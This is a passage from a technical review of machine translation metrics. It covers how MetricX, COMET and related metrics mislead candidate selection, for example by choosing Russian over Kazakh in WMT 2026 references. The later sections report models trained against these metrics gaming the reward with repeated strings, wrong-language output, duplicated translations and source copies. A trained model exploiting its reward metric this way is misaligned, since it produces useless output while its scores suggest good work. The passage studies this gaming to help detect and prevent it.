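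| English–German speech | 1.77 | 2.44 | 3.65 |

For user reviews, selecting translations with MetricX nearly doubled the accuracy penalty from Chinese to English but cut it by more than half from English to German. The Chinese result rests on more text. The domain averages match the overall averages only if about 255 of the 400 Chinese segments were user reviews, compared with about 55 of the 400 English ones. With those counts, the penalty rose by the equivalent of about 58 major errors from Chinese to English and fell by the equivalent of about 16 from English to German.

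For the Chinese reviews, the total penalty was also significantly higher with MetricX than with greedy decoding (2.93 against 2.28). For the English reviews, the total fell only from 3.66 to 3.30, which was not significant, because the penalty for "other" errors rose from 0.77 to 2.04. Some of the apparent gain in accuracy may come from how errors were labelled, because Kovacs and colleagues count terminology under "other". *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) includes wrong terms under mistranslation, and *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) also treats them as accuracy errors in its English–Spanish data.

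### "Not yet" becomes "not in stock"

One Chinese example comes from a customer's account of a late delivery. The customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the next sentence is 卖家说还没，下午才能发 (roughly, "The seller says not yet, it can only go out in the afternoon"). Greedy decoding kept the "not yet", but MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet.

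The table shows how four of the selected translations express the seller's answer. The MetricX and xCOMET-XXL scores use the human reference, while CometKiwi-XXL evaluates each full translation using only the source. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Chosen by | Seller's answer | Accuracy penalty | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | "not yet" | 0 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.83 |
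| MetricX, xCOMET-XXL | "don't have it in stock yet" | 10 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.70 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | "was not ready yet" | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| MetricX-QE, then MetricX | "is not yet ready" | 5 | 0.432 | 0.998 | 0.84 |

The rater gave the "in stock" version 10 penalty points for accuracy, the equivalent of two major errors. MetricX still scored it 0.4 points better than the greedy translation on a 25-point scale. MetricX also scored it 0.005 points better than the version CometKiwi-XXL selected, in which the rater marked no errors.

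xCOMET-XXL scored all four translations between 0.998 and 1.000, so it hardly distinguished them. Its preference for the wrong one, by 0.001 over the greedy translation, may reflect wording more than meaning. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes the same problem on the WMT 2024 test set, where strong systems now make few errors in high-resource languages. Differences in xCOMET scores there depend more on which words the metric favours than on actual errors.

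The example is also hard for any metric that scores one sentence at a time. The Chinese means only "not yet", and the question about shipping is in the previous sentence, which the raters could read. Without that sentence, "not yet in stock" is a possible reading of the source, though only a guess.

### Errors that many samples share

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because MBR decoding with MetricX compares each candidate only with the pseudo-references, not the source. If many samples contain the same fluent error, they raise one another's scores.

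The calculation for the museum example, where one of the four pseudo-references had the wrong year, extends to any share of faulty samples. If a share q of the pseudo-references contains the error and the metric deducts p for each disagreement, a faulty candidate whose better wording is worth w wins when

w > (1 − 2q)p

If 10% of the samples contain the error, the faulty candidate needs good enough wording to offset 80% of the penalty. At 40%, it needs to offset only 20%, and above 50% it wins even without better wording. Randomly sampled wrong digits will seldom match, but many samples may share the same misreading of an ambiguous phrase.

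The ratings suggest that this explanation, though plausible, isn't the main one. QE metrics use no pseudo-references, yet selection by MetricX-QE raised the Chinese–English accuracy penalty to 2.54, almost exactly as much as selection by MetricX did. In the shop example, MetricX preferred the wrong translation even with the human reference.

Kovacs and colleagues also calculated how well metric scores agreed with the raters' total penalties. In five of the six language pairs, MetricX agreed better with the raters when it used the pseudo-references than when it used a human reference. The opposite would be expected if shared errors in the pseudo-references were misleading it. For Chinese to English, the rank correlation was 0.289 with pseudo-references and 0.252 with the human reference. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an average over 128 pseudo-references is steadier than a score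 against one reference, and raters found many errors in the human references too.

xCOMET is a further difficulty for the explanation, because it does receive the source, and accuracy still fell when it made the choice. Shared errors could mislead it if it gives the source little weight, as Gain and colleagues found for COMET. But xCOMET-XXL and the 2023 version of MetricX also did poorly on planted additions in ACES, where the reference lacked the invented phrase. A general tolerance for plausible extra detail would explain both results without any shared errors.

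One way of combining metrics kept the 32 candidates that MetricX-QE scored best and then applied MBR decoding with MetricX. This took the source text into account, but the Chinese–English accuracy penalty fell only from 2.57 to 2.34. Averaging each candidate's rank under a wider set of metrics lowered it to 1.80, close to the 1.72 of greedy decoding. The larger drop suggests that much of the damage came from preferences peculiar to one family of metrics, which is also how Kovacs and colleagues explain the success of combined metrics.

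They also propose that earlier gains from MBR decoding came mostly from fluency and style, which modern language models already handle well. Freitag and colleagues' counts only partly fit this, since mistranslations and omissions also fell. The older model that produced those translations made many more errors from English to German than the human translator did, so selecting translations with a metric could remove more errors of every kind.

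### One rater per segment

In Kovacs and colleagues' study, one rater scored all the translations of a given segment, which makes the comparison between decoders fairer because a strict rater is equally strict with all of them. However, nobody else checked that rater's decisions. In the shop example, the rater deducted five accuracy points for "is not yet ready" and none for "was not ready yet", although the two mean nearly the same thing. Such inconsistencies should largely average out over 400 segments, but they make scores for single examples and small domains unreliable.

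Raters also miss accuracy errors. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared ordinary MQM with a version that shows two translations side by side. From Chinese to English, raters marked more major accuracy errors with the side-by-side version. A check of 50 segments from one system found that raters using ordinary MQM had left many of these errors unmarked and had labelled others as terminology or style problems.

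If raters miss errors more easily in fluent translations, metric-driven selection could reduce accuracy more than the ratings indicate. The published averages also combine all accuracy errors, so they don't show how many involved numbers, names, omissions or additions. Kovacs and colleagues released their ratings, which would allow a count of each type.

### Later human studies

Human studies from 2025 and 2026 give less detail about error types. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had four bilingual annotators rate English–Japanese translations under ESA. Choosing from 1,024 samples with the 2022 version of CometKiwi raised the average score for all five sizes of Qwen2.5, with gains ranging from about 5 points for the largest to 23 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

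This doesn't contradict the 2024 results. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with a single random sample, which is usually worse than greedy output, and they rated only 50 segments per model size. ESA also doesn't separate accuracy errors from fluency errors, so a translation could score higher overall despite being less accurate.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, used human scores from WMT 2024 to examine a system that selected English–Chinese translations by COMET. The system's COMET scores were inflated relative to the human scores, but the analysis used overall scores, so it doesn't identify the errors responsible.

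In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to judge accuracy, fluency and style separately. They generated 30 translations of each text with Qwen3-32B in two ways, independently or by repeatedly asking the model for a better version. They then used CometKiwi-XL to select one translation from each set. On average across five target languages, annotators rated the translations selected from the repeated attempts higher for fluency and style, but those selected from the independent samples higher for accuracy.

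Their explanation for the loss of accuracy is that the source has less influence on the model as the conversation grows. Selection by CometKiwi-XL evidently didn't make up for this loss. The candidate pool can therefore cause the same tradeoff between fluency and accuracy that Kovacs and colleagues attribute to the metric. The annotators didn't compare translations selected from independent samples with single direct translations, so their judgments can't isolate the metric's own effect on accuracy.

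## Copied source text and the wrong language in 2026 candidate selection

A QE metric may fail to reject an accurate Russian translation when the user asked for Kazakh, because its input usually doesn't specify the requested language. A human rater would reject the translation at once because it is useless to that user.

Learned metrics build on language models that give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, even across languages. This lets a metric compare an English source with a Kazakh translation, but a Russian translation may match the source just as closely. An untranslated copy matches it perfectly, because the translation vector h in COMET's formula then equals the source vector x. Every entry of |h − x| is therefore zero, while even an excellent translation only gets close to zero.

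A metric could still learn to give low scores to copies and wrong-language output if its training data included enough rated examples of them. A reference translation also helps because it is an example of the requested language, although the metric may not use it that way.

### How COMET scores the wrong language

In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) took one WMT 2023 system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese and swapped them between languages. For example, COMET-22 scored the Russian output as if the user had asked for Ukrainian, using a Ukrainian reference. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

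| Output | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

Output in the wrong language always lowered the average score, but Russian in place of Ukrainian lowered it by only 0.025, so a Russian candidate could easily outscore a clumsy Ukrainian one. A distant language lowered the score much more, though even Chinese output scored higher than an unrelated sentence in the requested language.

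COMET-22 always had a human reference in the right language, so a QE metric would probably do worse. Zouhar and colleagues left CometKiwi out of this test because, without a reference, its input doesn't indicate which language the user wanted.

*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) states that COMET does not penalize output in the wrong language, such as Russian instead of Ukrainian. This is nearly true for Russian and Ukrainian but not for Chinese. The study also found that language models answered in the wrong language more often when the prompt contained many mistakes, so a prompt's wording affects how many wrong-language candidates a pool contains.

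Empty output is a smaller risk for selection. From German to English, CometKiwi gave empty translations an average score of 0.537, compared with 0.447 for fluent but unrelated sentences and 0.794 for real translations. Across eight translation directions, an empty line outscored the real translation in only 21 of 12,861 cases with COMET-22 and 25 with CometKiwi. To be selected, an empty line would have to outscore every other candidate in the pool. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to zero for empty and wrong-language output, and checking results with BLEU or chrF.

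### The Metric Score Landscape Challenge

WMT's main tests of metrics use output from strong translation systems. *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)* (Lo, Larkin and Knowles, 2023) added translations of low and medium quality, and later editions added text in the wrong language.

For the second edition, *MSLC24* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2024) took ten English news segments that each had two human translations into German. One German translation served as the reference. The metrics scored the other German translation, a human translation into Spanish, and a readable mixture of the two. The table shows in how many of the ten cases a metric scored the first text at least as well as the second. GEMBA-ESA, like GEMBA-MQM, prompts a language model.

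| Metric | Uses a reference | German vs. Spanish | Mixture vs. Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | yes | 10 | 10 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 10 | 3 |
| MetricX-24 | yes | 10 | 2 |
| CometKiwi | no | 4 | 1 |
| xCOMET | no | 6 | 2 |
| MetricX-24 QE | no | 10 | 0 |
| GEMBA-ESA | no | 10 | 10 |

CometKiwi scored the Spanish translation higher than the German one in six of ten cases, although the task was to translate into German. MetricX-24 QE never did this, but it always scored the fully Spanish text higher than the text that was partly in German. GEMBA-ESA got every comparison right. Prompt-based metrics like GEMBA-ESA may have an advantage because the prompt can name the requested language.

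*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025), the latest edition, repeated the comparison with Chinese as the requested language. For each of 18 Japanese news segments, it compared an English version with a mixture of English and Chinese. CometKiwi and UvA-MT scored the English text higher in 17 of 18 cases. MetricX-25 did so in 16, even though it had a Chinese reference.

Two other metrics that use no reference, mr7.2.1 and Polycand-2, did the opposite. The first prompts the language model Gemma 3. The second is based on COMET but also reads two alternative translations of the same source, which may reveal the requested language.

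These tests are very small, and it is debatable how a metric should score mixed text. The English in MSLC25 was also the original that translators had translated into Japanese and Chinese, so it was probably the best-written version. Still, each metric's results were consistent.

Adding a language label to the input may not be enough. In another part of MSLC25, the metrics scored 20 pairs of English sentences that differed only in British or American spelling. Relabelling the target as British, American or unspecified English never changed which version a metric scored higher.

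In 2024 the WMT organizers used versions of MetricX and CometKiwi to decide which systems human annotators would evaluate. Knowles and colleagues criticized this because related metrics gave some empty translations high scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that CometKiwi-XL was again part of the automatic ranking in 2025, alongside other kinds of metrics.

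### Russian winners in a search for Kazakh

None of these tests involved choosing from a large candidate pool. Kanojia and colleagues chose from such a pool in 2026 while building pseudo-references for WMT's main translation task, in which ten language pairs had no human references. WMT (2026) told metrics task participants that any references would be machine translations that people had post-edited or that software had selected and reviewed. A wrongly selected reference could therefore affect the score of every system compared with it.

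The source material was 3,277 documents in 16 language pairs. Seven models translated them under up to five prompt conditions, for a total of 26 combinations of model and prompt. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five open-weight models, some of them specialized in translation. The prompts that added a description of a video or screenshot applied to only 2,706 of the documents, so not every combination covered the full set.

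Kanojia and colleagues ranked each document's candidates by MetricX-24 and separately by CometKiwi-XL, both without references, and kept the candidate with the best average rank. They then ran py3langid, a language identification program, on the selected translations, and it flagged 154 documents as being in the wrong language. The table also shows the results of two later methods, reranking by agreement and a language penalty.

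| Requested language | Documents | Average rank | Reranking by agreement | Language penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | 29 | 0 |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Indonesian | 198 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| All others | 2,485 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3,277** | **154** | **87** | **0** |

The Indonesian cases were false alarms, because py3langid had misidentified correct Indonesian as Malay. Without them, 145 winners were in the wrong language. This is 4% of all documents, but 27% of those for Kazakh and 32% for Belarusian.

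The substitutes were mostly Russian and Ukrainian. Of the 54 wrong-language winners for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. For Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. For Armenian, 13 of 14 were in Russian. Kazakh and Armenian are not closely related to Russian, so language similarity can't fully explain the substitutions. Kanojia and colleagues point out that each of these languages has a regional neighbour with far more training data. A model may write better Russian than Kazakh, and a metric may be better at recognizing good Russian than good Kazakh.

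Every document's pool contained a usable translation in the right language, produced by GPT-5.5. For one source, a transcript of film dialogue, the instruction to the models named Kazakh twice, but EuroLLM, an open-weight model, wrote fluent Russian. MetricX-24 gave the Russian version a penalty of 1.65 and the best Kazakh version 2.58. CometKiwi and xCOMET also scored the Russian version highest, so no weighting of the three metrics would have rejected it.

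Speech transcripts like this one made up 64% of the documents but accounted for 127 of the 154 flagged winners (82%). The metrics scored the transcripts one utterance at a time, and many utterances are very short.

xCOMET's error marking did not expose the problem either. One selection method combined the choices of six others and ended up with the fewest marked errors of the eight selections compared, yet 131 of its documents were flagged as wrong-language. Fluent Russian seems to have given xCOMET little to mark.

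### No sign that copies won

Kanojia and colleagues list copies of the source among the faults they found in the candidate pools, but don't report how many copies won. By their language counts, 127 of the 145 genuine cases were the Russian and Ukrainian translations described above, all from English sources, so at most 18 winners could have been copies. Some of those 18 were probably in other wrong languages instead.

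They also cite Amrhein and Sennrich's 2022 experiment as a precedent, saying that its decoder selected untranslated copies of the source as well as wrong numbers. But Amrhein and Sennrich report no selected copies. They used copies only as a control, which COMET scored far below the human reference.

It is therefore plausible that a QE metric might choose a copy, but neither study shows this happening. The evidence that QE metrics choose translations in the wrong language is much stronger. In the earlier experiment, for example, reranking by CometKiwi raised the share of Alpaca's translations into Ukrainian that came out in the wrong language.

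### Why agreement removed only half

Kanojia and colleagues first tried to fix the selection by applying MBR decoding with COMET to the top three candidates by average rank, so each candidate had only the other two as pseudo-references.

Suppose that two of the three candidates are in Russian and one is in Kazakh, and that all three are equally good apart from the language. Two texts in the same language score s against each other, and two texts in different languages score t, which is lower. The averages are then:

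- Russian candidates: (s + t)/2
- Kazakh candidate: t

A Russian candidate wins because the other Russian candidate raises its score. If two candidates were in Kazakh and one in Russian, the same calculation would select a Kazakh one. In this simplified case, reranking corrects the language only when most of the top three candidates are already in the right language, and it can replace a top candidate in the right language with one in the wrong language.

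Wrong-language candidates also tend to come in groups, because the pool contains several translations from the same model. EuroLLM produced text in the wrong script for about 450 documents under each of three prompts that asked for an analysis before the translation, but for only 50 under the organizers' plain prompt.

Reranking reduced the number of flagged documents from 154 to 87. Without the Indonesian false alarms, the number fell from 145 to 74, so about half of the errors remained. Armenian improved most, from 14 cases to one. This may be because Russian candidates rarely held a majority among the top three, but the paper doesn't report those candidates' languages.

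Having GPT-5.5 edit the selected translations worked better. With a strict instruction about the target language, it left 19 documents flagged, 18 of them Indonesian false alarms. But it rewrote more than 98% of all documents to correct an error that affected fewer than 5%.

### A penalty for the wrong language

The final method applied the language check during selection. It first converted each candidate's MetricX score into a standard score:

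F(c) = (x(c) − μ) / σ

Here x(c) is the MetricX score of candidate c with the sign reversed, so that higher is better, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that document's candidates. If py3langid assigned the candidate to a language other than the requested one, the method replaced F(c) with

F(c) − 3p(c)

where p(c) is the identifier's confidence, from 0 to 1. A candidate that is certainly in the wrong language therefore loses three standard deviations. If the identifier is unsure, the candidate loses less and can still win.

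In the telephone example, μ was −8.42 and σ was 8.21. The Russian candidate had a standard score of 0.82 and the Kazakh candidate 0.71. The identifier classified the Russian text with full confidence, which lowered that candidate's score to −2.18, so the Kazakh candidate was selected.

The method ranked candidates mainly by MetricX because MetricX had agreed best with human ratings from 2025. Among near-ties, it kept the candidate with the fewest critical errors marked by xCOMET, then considered agreement with the other candidates. It also replaced 29 poor selections with edited versions.

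To find out how strong the penalty had to be, Kanojia and colleagues varied the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Wrong-language winners |
|---|---|
| 0 | 162 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 |

Without the penalty, selection led by MetricX produced more wrong-language winners than selection by the average rank of MetricX and CometKiwi. CometKiwi is therefore not the only metric with this fault, although MetricX-24 QE got all ten German–Spanish pairs right in MSLC24. Even a multiplier of 0.5 removed most of the errors, because the wrong-language winners had usually led by only a small margin.

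The penalty worsened the average MetricX score by only about 0.05 points on the 25-point scale. With the penalty, the average was 4.005, slightly better than the 4.068 of the original selection. That improvement is weak evidence of better quality, since the new method chose mainly by MetricX while the old one also used CometKiwi. The average CometKiwi score fell from 0.670 to 0.654.

The count of zero also needs some caution, because Kanojia and colleagues measured it with the same language identifier that the penalty used. If py3langid misidentifies a Russian text as Kazakh, both the penalty and the count miss it. It also confused Indonesian with Malay, so the method penalized correct Indonesian candidates. Knowles and colleagues warned in 2024 that good language identification may not exist for low-resource languages, where wrong-language output is a particular risk.

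### Human ratings of the selected references

WMT's annotators later rated these references under ESA as if they came from a participating system. The ratings cover 2,292 of the documents, divided into 7,666 segments. Averaged over segments, the references scored 75.8 out of 100 and placed thirteenth of 44 systems.

Kanojia and colleagues grouped the segments by which model produced the selected translation, then compared the translations in each group with those from six of the strongest systems for the same segments.

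| Selected translation came from | Segments | Average ESA | Compared with the six systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 2.1 points behind to 0.9 ahead |
| An open-weight model | 2,541 | 65.2 | 14.4 to 17.3 points behind |
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, spoken documents only | 584 | 80.1 | 0.4 to 3.5 points ahead |
| An open-weight model, spoken documents only | 931 | 52.5 | 23.5 to 25.5 points behind |

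Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry scored 82.5 on the second group and 82.8 on the first, so the documents in the second group were not harder to translate. The near-tie in the first group is less informative, because the six systems included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the models that had produced the selected translations.

The shortfall came mostly from two translation-specialized models, TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5. On the rated documents, MetricX gave TranslateGemma's candidates the lowest (best) average penalty of any model, 4.63, compared with 5.06 for GPT-5.5 and 5.11 for Gemini. But in the human ratings, averaged by document, references from TranslateGemma scored 54.1 and those from HY-MT1.5 scored 52.8, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for Gemini.

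All of these references had passed the language check, so the penalty corrected one fault in the selection but left a larger one. Missing context may be part of the reason. Annotators judged spoken documents against the original video, while the metrics scored isolated utterances from the transcript. Kanojia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The penalty may have improved quality indirectly in Kazakh and Armenian. For both, few open-weight candidates were in the right language and good enough to be selected, so the method mostly chose translations from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The references scored only 3.1 points below the six systems for Kazakh and 1.2 for Armenian, compared with 5.9 on average over all languages. For Belarusian the gap was 9.0 points, although most of the selected translations also came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Nobody rated the selections made without the penalty,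 so its effect on human scores is an estimate.

The entry by Wu and colleagues, one of the six systems compared, chose among its candidates by comparing them with one another in a round-robin vote. It scored 14.4 points higher than the references on the segments where the selection had kept an open-weight model's translation. The two teams had different candidates, so the result can't be attributed to voting alone.

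Imperfect references can still produce good rankings of translation systems. On segments that also had human translations, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF, first against the selected references and then against the human ones. The two rankings agreed about equally well with human ratings, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. But none of those segments were in Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, where the language errors had been most common. In the wider evaluation, the selected references may also have favoured GPT-5.5, which had produced 23% of them. It had the highest chrF score of any system but placed eighth in the human ratings.

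## What training against a metric reveals beyond selection

The WMT 2026 selection could return Russian in place of Kazakh only because some models had written Russian. Training changes the model that writes the candidates, so it can expose a metric's weakness even for text that the models practically never produce. When developers use a metric's score as a reward, the model becomes more likely to produce text that the metric overrates.

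### How far each method reaches

If a model writes a certain string once in a billion samples, a pool of 1,000 samples will contain it about once in a million attempts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a more general limit for choosing the best of n samples by a fixed score:

KL ≤ log(n) − (n − 1)/n

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection shifts the outputs from what the model would normally write. With 1,024 samples, the divergence is at most 5.9, so selection makes the outputs it favours at most about 380 times as probable on geometric average.

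Training has no such fixed limit because its effects accumulate. Some methods make many small updates to the model, often with a penalty for moving far from the starting point, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a method that amounts to repeated selection. In each round, the model generated eight translations of each sentence and was then trained on the ones a QE metric scored highest. If the model learned each round's choices perfectly, a rare output that always scored highest could become up to eight times as probable per round, or about a billion times as probable after ten rounds.

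In one example, the Chinese source is a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. COMET-QE-DA, an early quality estimation metric, gave a correct English translation 2.84, a German translation 4.58, and the English translation followed by five invented drinking rules 5.60. Output in the wrong language or of the wrong length was rare early in training but surged later, while the reward kept rising.

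The worst case was translation between Ukrainian, English and Czech with the model NLLB-200-1.3B, where the average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. COMET-22 rose from 71.2 to 73.6, although it had human references and wasn't the reward. From Czech to Ukrainian, COMET-22 rose by 16.5 points while BLEURT fell by 13.3. He et al. read the output and found severe wrong-language errors. A metric related to the reward can therefore share its weakness and fail to show the damage. When they rejected wrong-language translations and those with implausible lengths during training, BLEURT rose to 65.9.

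### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used training specifically to test metrics. They first trained ordinary translation models, then continued with minimum risk training, which lowers

risk = Σ over ŷ of P(ŷ | x) Δ(ŷ, y)

P(ŷ | x) is the probability the model gives to translation ŷ of source x. Δ is a loss that gets smaller as the metric scores ŷ better against the human reference y. The sum runs over 12 candidates from beam search, and training moves probability toward those that score better on the metric.

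With BLEURT as the metric, the English–German model began to answer unrelated sentences with the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff. The two most common versions accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test outputs. This is a universal translation, a single string that scores well against practically any reference. BLEURT gave the review these scores:

| Reference | BLEURT score |
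|---|---|
| "123" | 0.869 |
| "a" | 0.897 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.834 |

BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a pretrained language model assigns to it, had a different weakness. After training on BARTScore, the German–English model often repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. The two most common versions of this repetition made up 278 of the 3,003 outputs.

To see which metrics withstood this training, Yan and colleagues trained on each one and tracked the others. The table gives the percentage change in BLEU when the metric used for training peaked. The UniTE column is for the version that uses only the translation and the reference.

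| Direction | BLEURT | BARTScore | COMET | UniTE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | −100 | −100 | −15 | −32 | +1 |
| English–Chinese | −97 | −100 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| English–Finnish | −51 | −100 | −12 | −15 | −1 |
| German–English | −1 | −100 | −5 | −17 | 0 |
| Chinese–English | −7 | −98 | −7 | −12 | 0 |
| Finnish–English | −4 | −8 | −3 | −11 | −2 |

BLEURT failed only in translation out of English, and BARTScore failed in five of six directions. COMET (a 2020 version trained on MQM), UniTE and BERTScore never caused a collapse. BLEU dropped moderately with COMET and UniTE, which could be due to harmless paraphrasing, although 32% is a large drop to explain that way. Nobody rated the translations.

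Yan and colleagues propose two causes, biased data and the way a metric works. The English–German training corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, which makes such sentences easy for the translation model to produce, and they suggest that BLEURT's training data has a related bias. The second cause affects BARTScore, which relies on generation probabilities and so tends to favour text that is easy to generate, such as repeated simple words.

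The first cause better explains why the model produced a hotel review than why BLEURT scores that review 0.87 against "123". BLEURT also failed on English-to-Chinese translation, where the translation model was trained on a different corpus. Retraining without the hotel reviews would have tested the explanation more directly.

The remedies added information about individual words. Yan and colleagues combined minimum risk training with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the reference. When that loss made up 40% or 60% of the total, the other metrics stopped falling. Averaging BLEURT with BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, also prevented the collapse.

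Averaging BLEURT with COMET also repaired the training, although COMET compares whole-sentence vectors. A second metric may therefore help because it doesn't share the first one's weakness. With BLEURT alone, the test outputs had about as much variety as 96 equally common sentences. With either combination, they were as varied as the human references. None of these fixes changed BLEURT itself, so on its own it would still give the hotel review a high score.

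### COMET has one too

COMET may still have a universal translation, even though training against it did not find one. On the English–German task, its score peaked after 550 training steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT. Training may have stopped at a good solution before finding a bad one.

In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) searched directly for such a string in COMET-22, a later version. They looked for one sentence vector that scored well with all the sources and references in the WMT 2023 test set. They used a second model to turn this vector into text, then replaced the text's tokens one at a time, keeping every change that raised the average score.

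For English to Japanese, the result is a jumble of Japanese fragments, a Czech word and pictograms. They compared it on the WMT 2024 test set with real translations from the smallest version of M2M100:

| Output | English–Japanese: COMET-22 | chrF | English–German: COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| One fixed string | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

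M2M100 is a weak system, and the string scores less than two points above it in German, so a good modern translation would usually outscore the string. The failure is still serious because the string translates nothing. The vector found in the first step scored even higher, 91.1 for Japanese and 97.1 for German. COMET's final layer therefore rates a single vector as an excellent translation of almost anything, and COMET is protected mainly because it is hard to find text that produces that vector.

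### Training on MetricX-24

Newer metrics have also failed as rewards. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate using only source sentences, so the reward had to come from a QE metric. They report several kinds of bad output that MetricX-24 and xCOMET score well without a reference. The table shows four outputs for an English sentence about gymnasts' safety that was to be translated into Chinese. It gives MetricX scores as the usual penalties, where lower is better, whereas the paper reverses their sign so that they run from −25 to 0.

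| Output | MetricX-24 penalty | xCOMET score |
|---|---|---|
| Korean translation | 2.36 | 97.90 |
| English paraphrase of the source | 3.08 | −99.19 |
| Chinese translation with an invented clause | 2.05 | 81.06 |
| Chinese translation given twice | 2.91 | 89.97 |

The score of −99.19 is off xCOMET's scale, which runs from 0 to 100, and is probably a misprint for 99.19. MetricX's penalties are equivalent to two or three minor MQM errors, although the Korean and English outputs are useless to someone who asked for Chinese. The paper gives no score for a correct translation of this sentence, so the example doesn't show that the bad outputs would score better than a correct one. In a clearer French–German example, MetricX gave an Italian translation a penalty of 0.35 and a French paraphrase 0.37, so even a perfect German translation could score at most 0.37 points better.

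Training showed the effect of such small margins. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model, on 1,016 language directions that the models already translated poorly but not hopelessly. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The table reports spBLEU, a version of BLEU suited to many languages, averaged over translation out of the main test languages.

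| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.7 |
| MetricX-24 | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.4 |
| MetricX-24, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.1 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.0 | – |

The language check uses a language identification program and gives any translation in the wrong language the worst possible reward, −25. A second program looks for passages in another language within a translation, because the first often missed text that mixed languages.

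The word-alignment score detects missing and added content. An embedding model compares the words of the source and the translation, and two words count as a pair if each matches the other closely enough. The score is an F1 score, so unmatched words in either text lower it. A copied source would align perfectly, so this score only works together with the language check.

The model trained with the language check alone had a lower spBLEU score than the original model. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to added content, but the translation lengths only partly support this, because the original model's translations were even longer. The xCOMET score rose from 65.7 to 70.8, even though the metric used human references and wrong-language output was scored as zero. That was slightly above the 70.3 of the model trained with word alignment.

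Human judges compared translations from the fully corrected model and the original. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the corrected model's translation in 42% of cases and the original's in about 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and about 10%. MetricX can therefore be a useful reward once other checks cover its weaknesses.

After training on the QE reward alone, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote its translation twice, as in the first table, in 100% of cases. The two 8-billion-parameter models did not. Liu and colleagues think that MetricX-24 and xCOMET treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly, but no experiment tested this explanation.

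### Copies of the source

Training gives clear evidence that copies of the source can score highest, which the 2026 selection experiment did not. Liu and colleagues report that models trained on QE rewards ended up repeating the source in some language directions, but they don't count copies separately from other wrong-language output.

In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour with xCOMET when they trained models to translate maths problems into English before solving them. The reward for a translation combined a metric's score with whether the final answer was right. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the translations from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the ten source languages for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

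| Source language | Before training | Trained with xCOMET | Trained with CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.7 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| German | 84.1 | 51.5 | 85.8 |
| Spanish | 87.3 | 51.5 | 89.0 |
| French | 85.9 | 54.9 | 87.2 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the drops to copying. Of these four languages, only Swahili was in the training data, so the copying spread to other languages that the model had previously translated well. All four use the Latin alphabet. The other six languages use different scripts, and their scores rose or stayed about the same, so the model may have learned to copy only text that looked somewhat like English.

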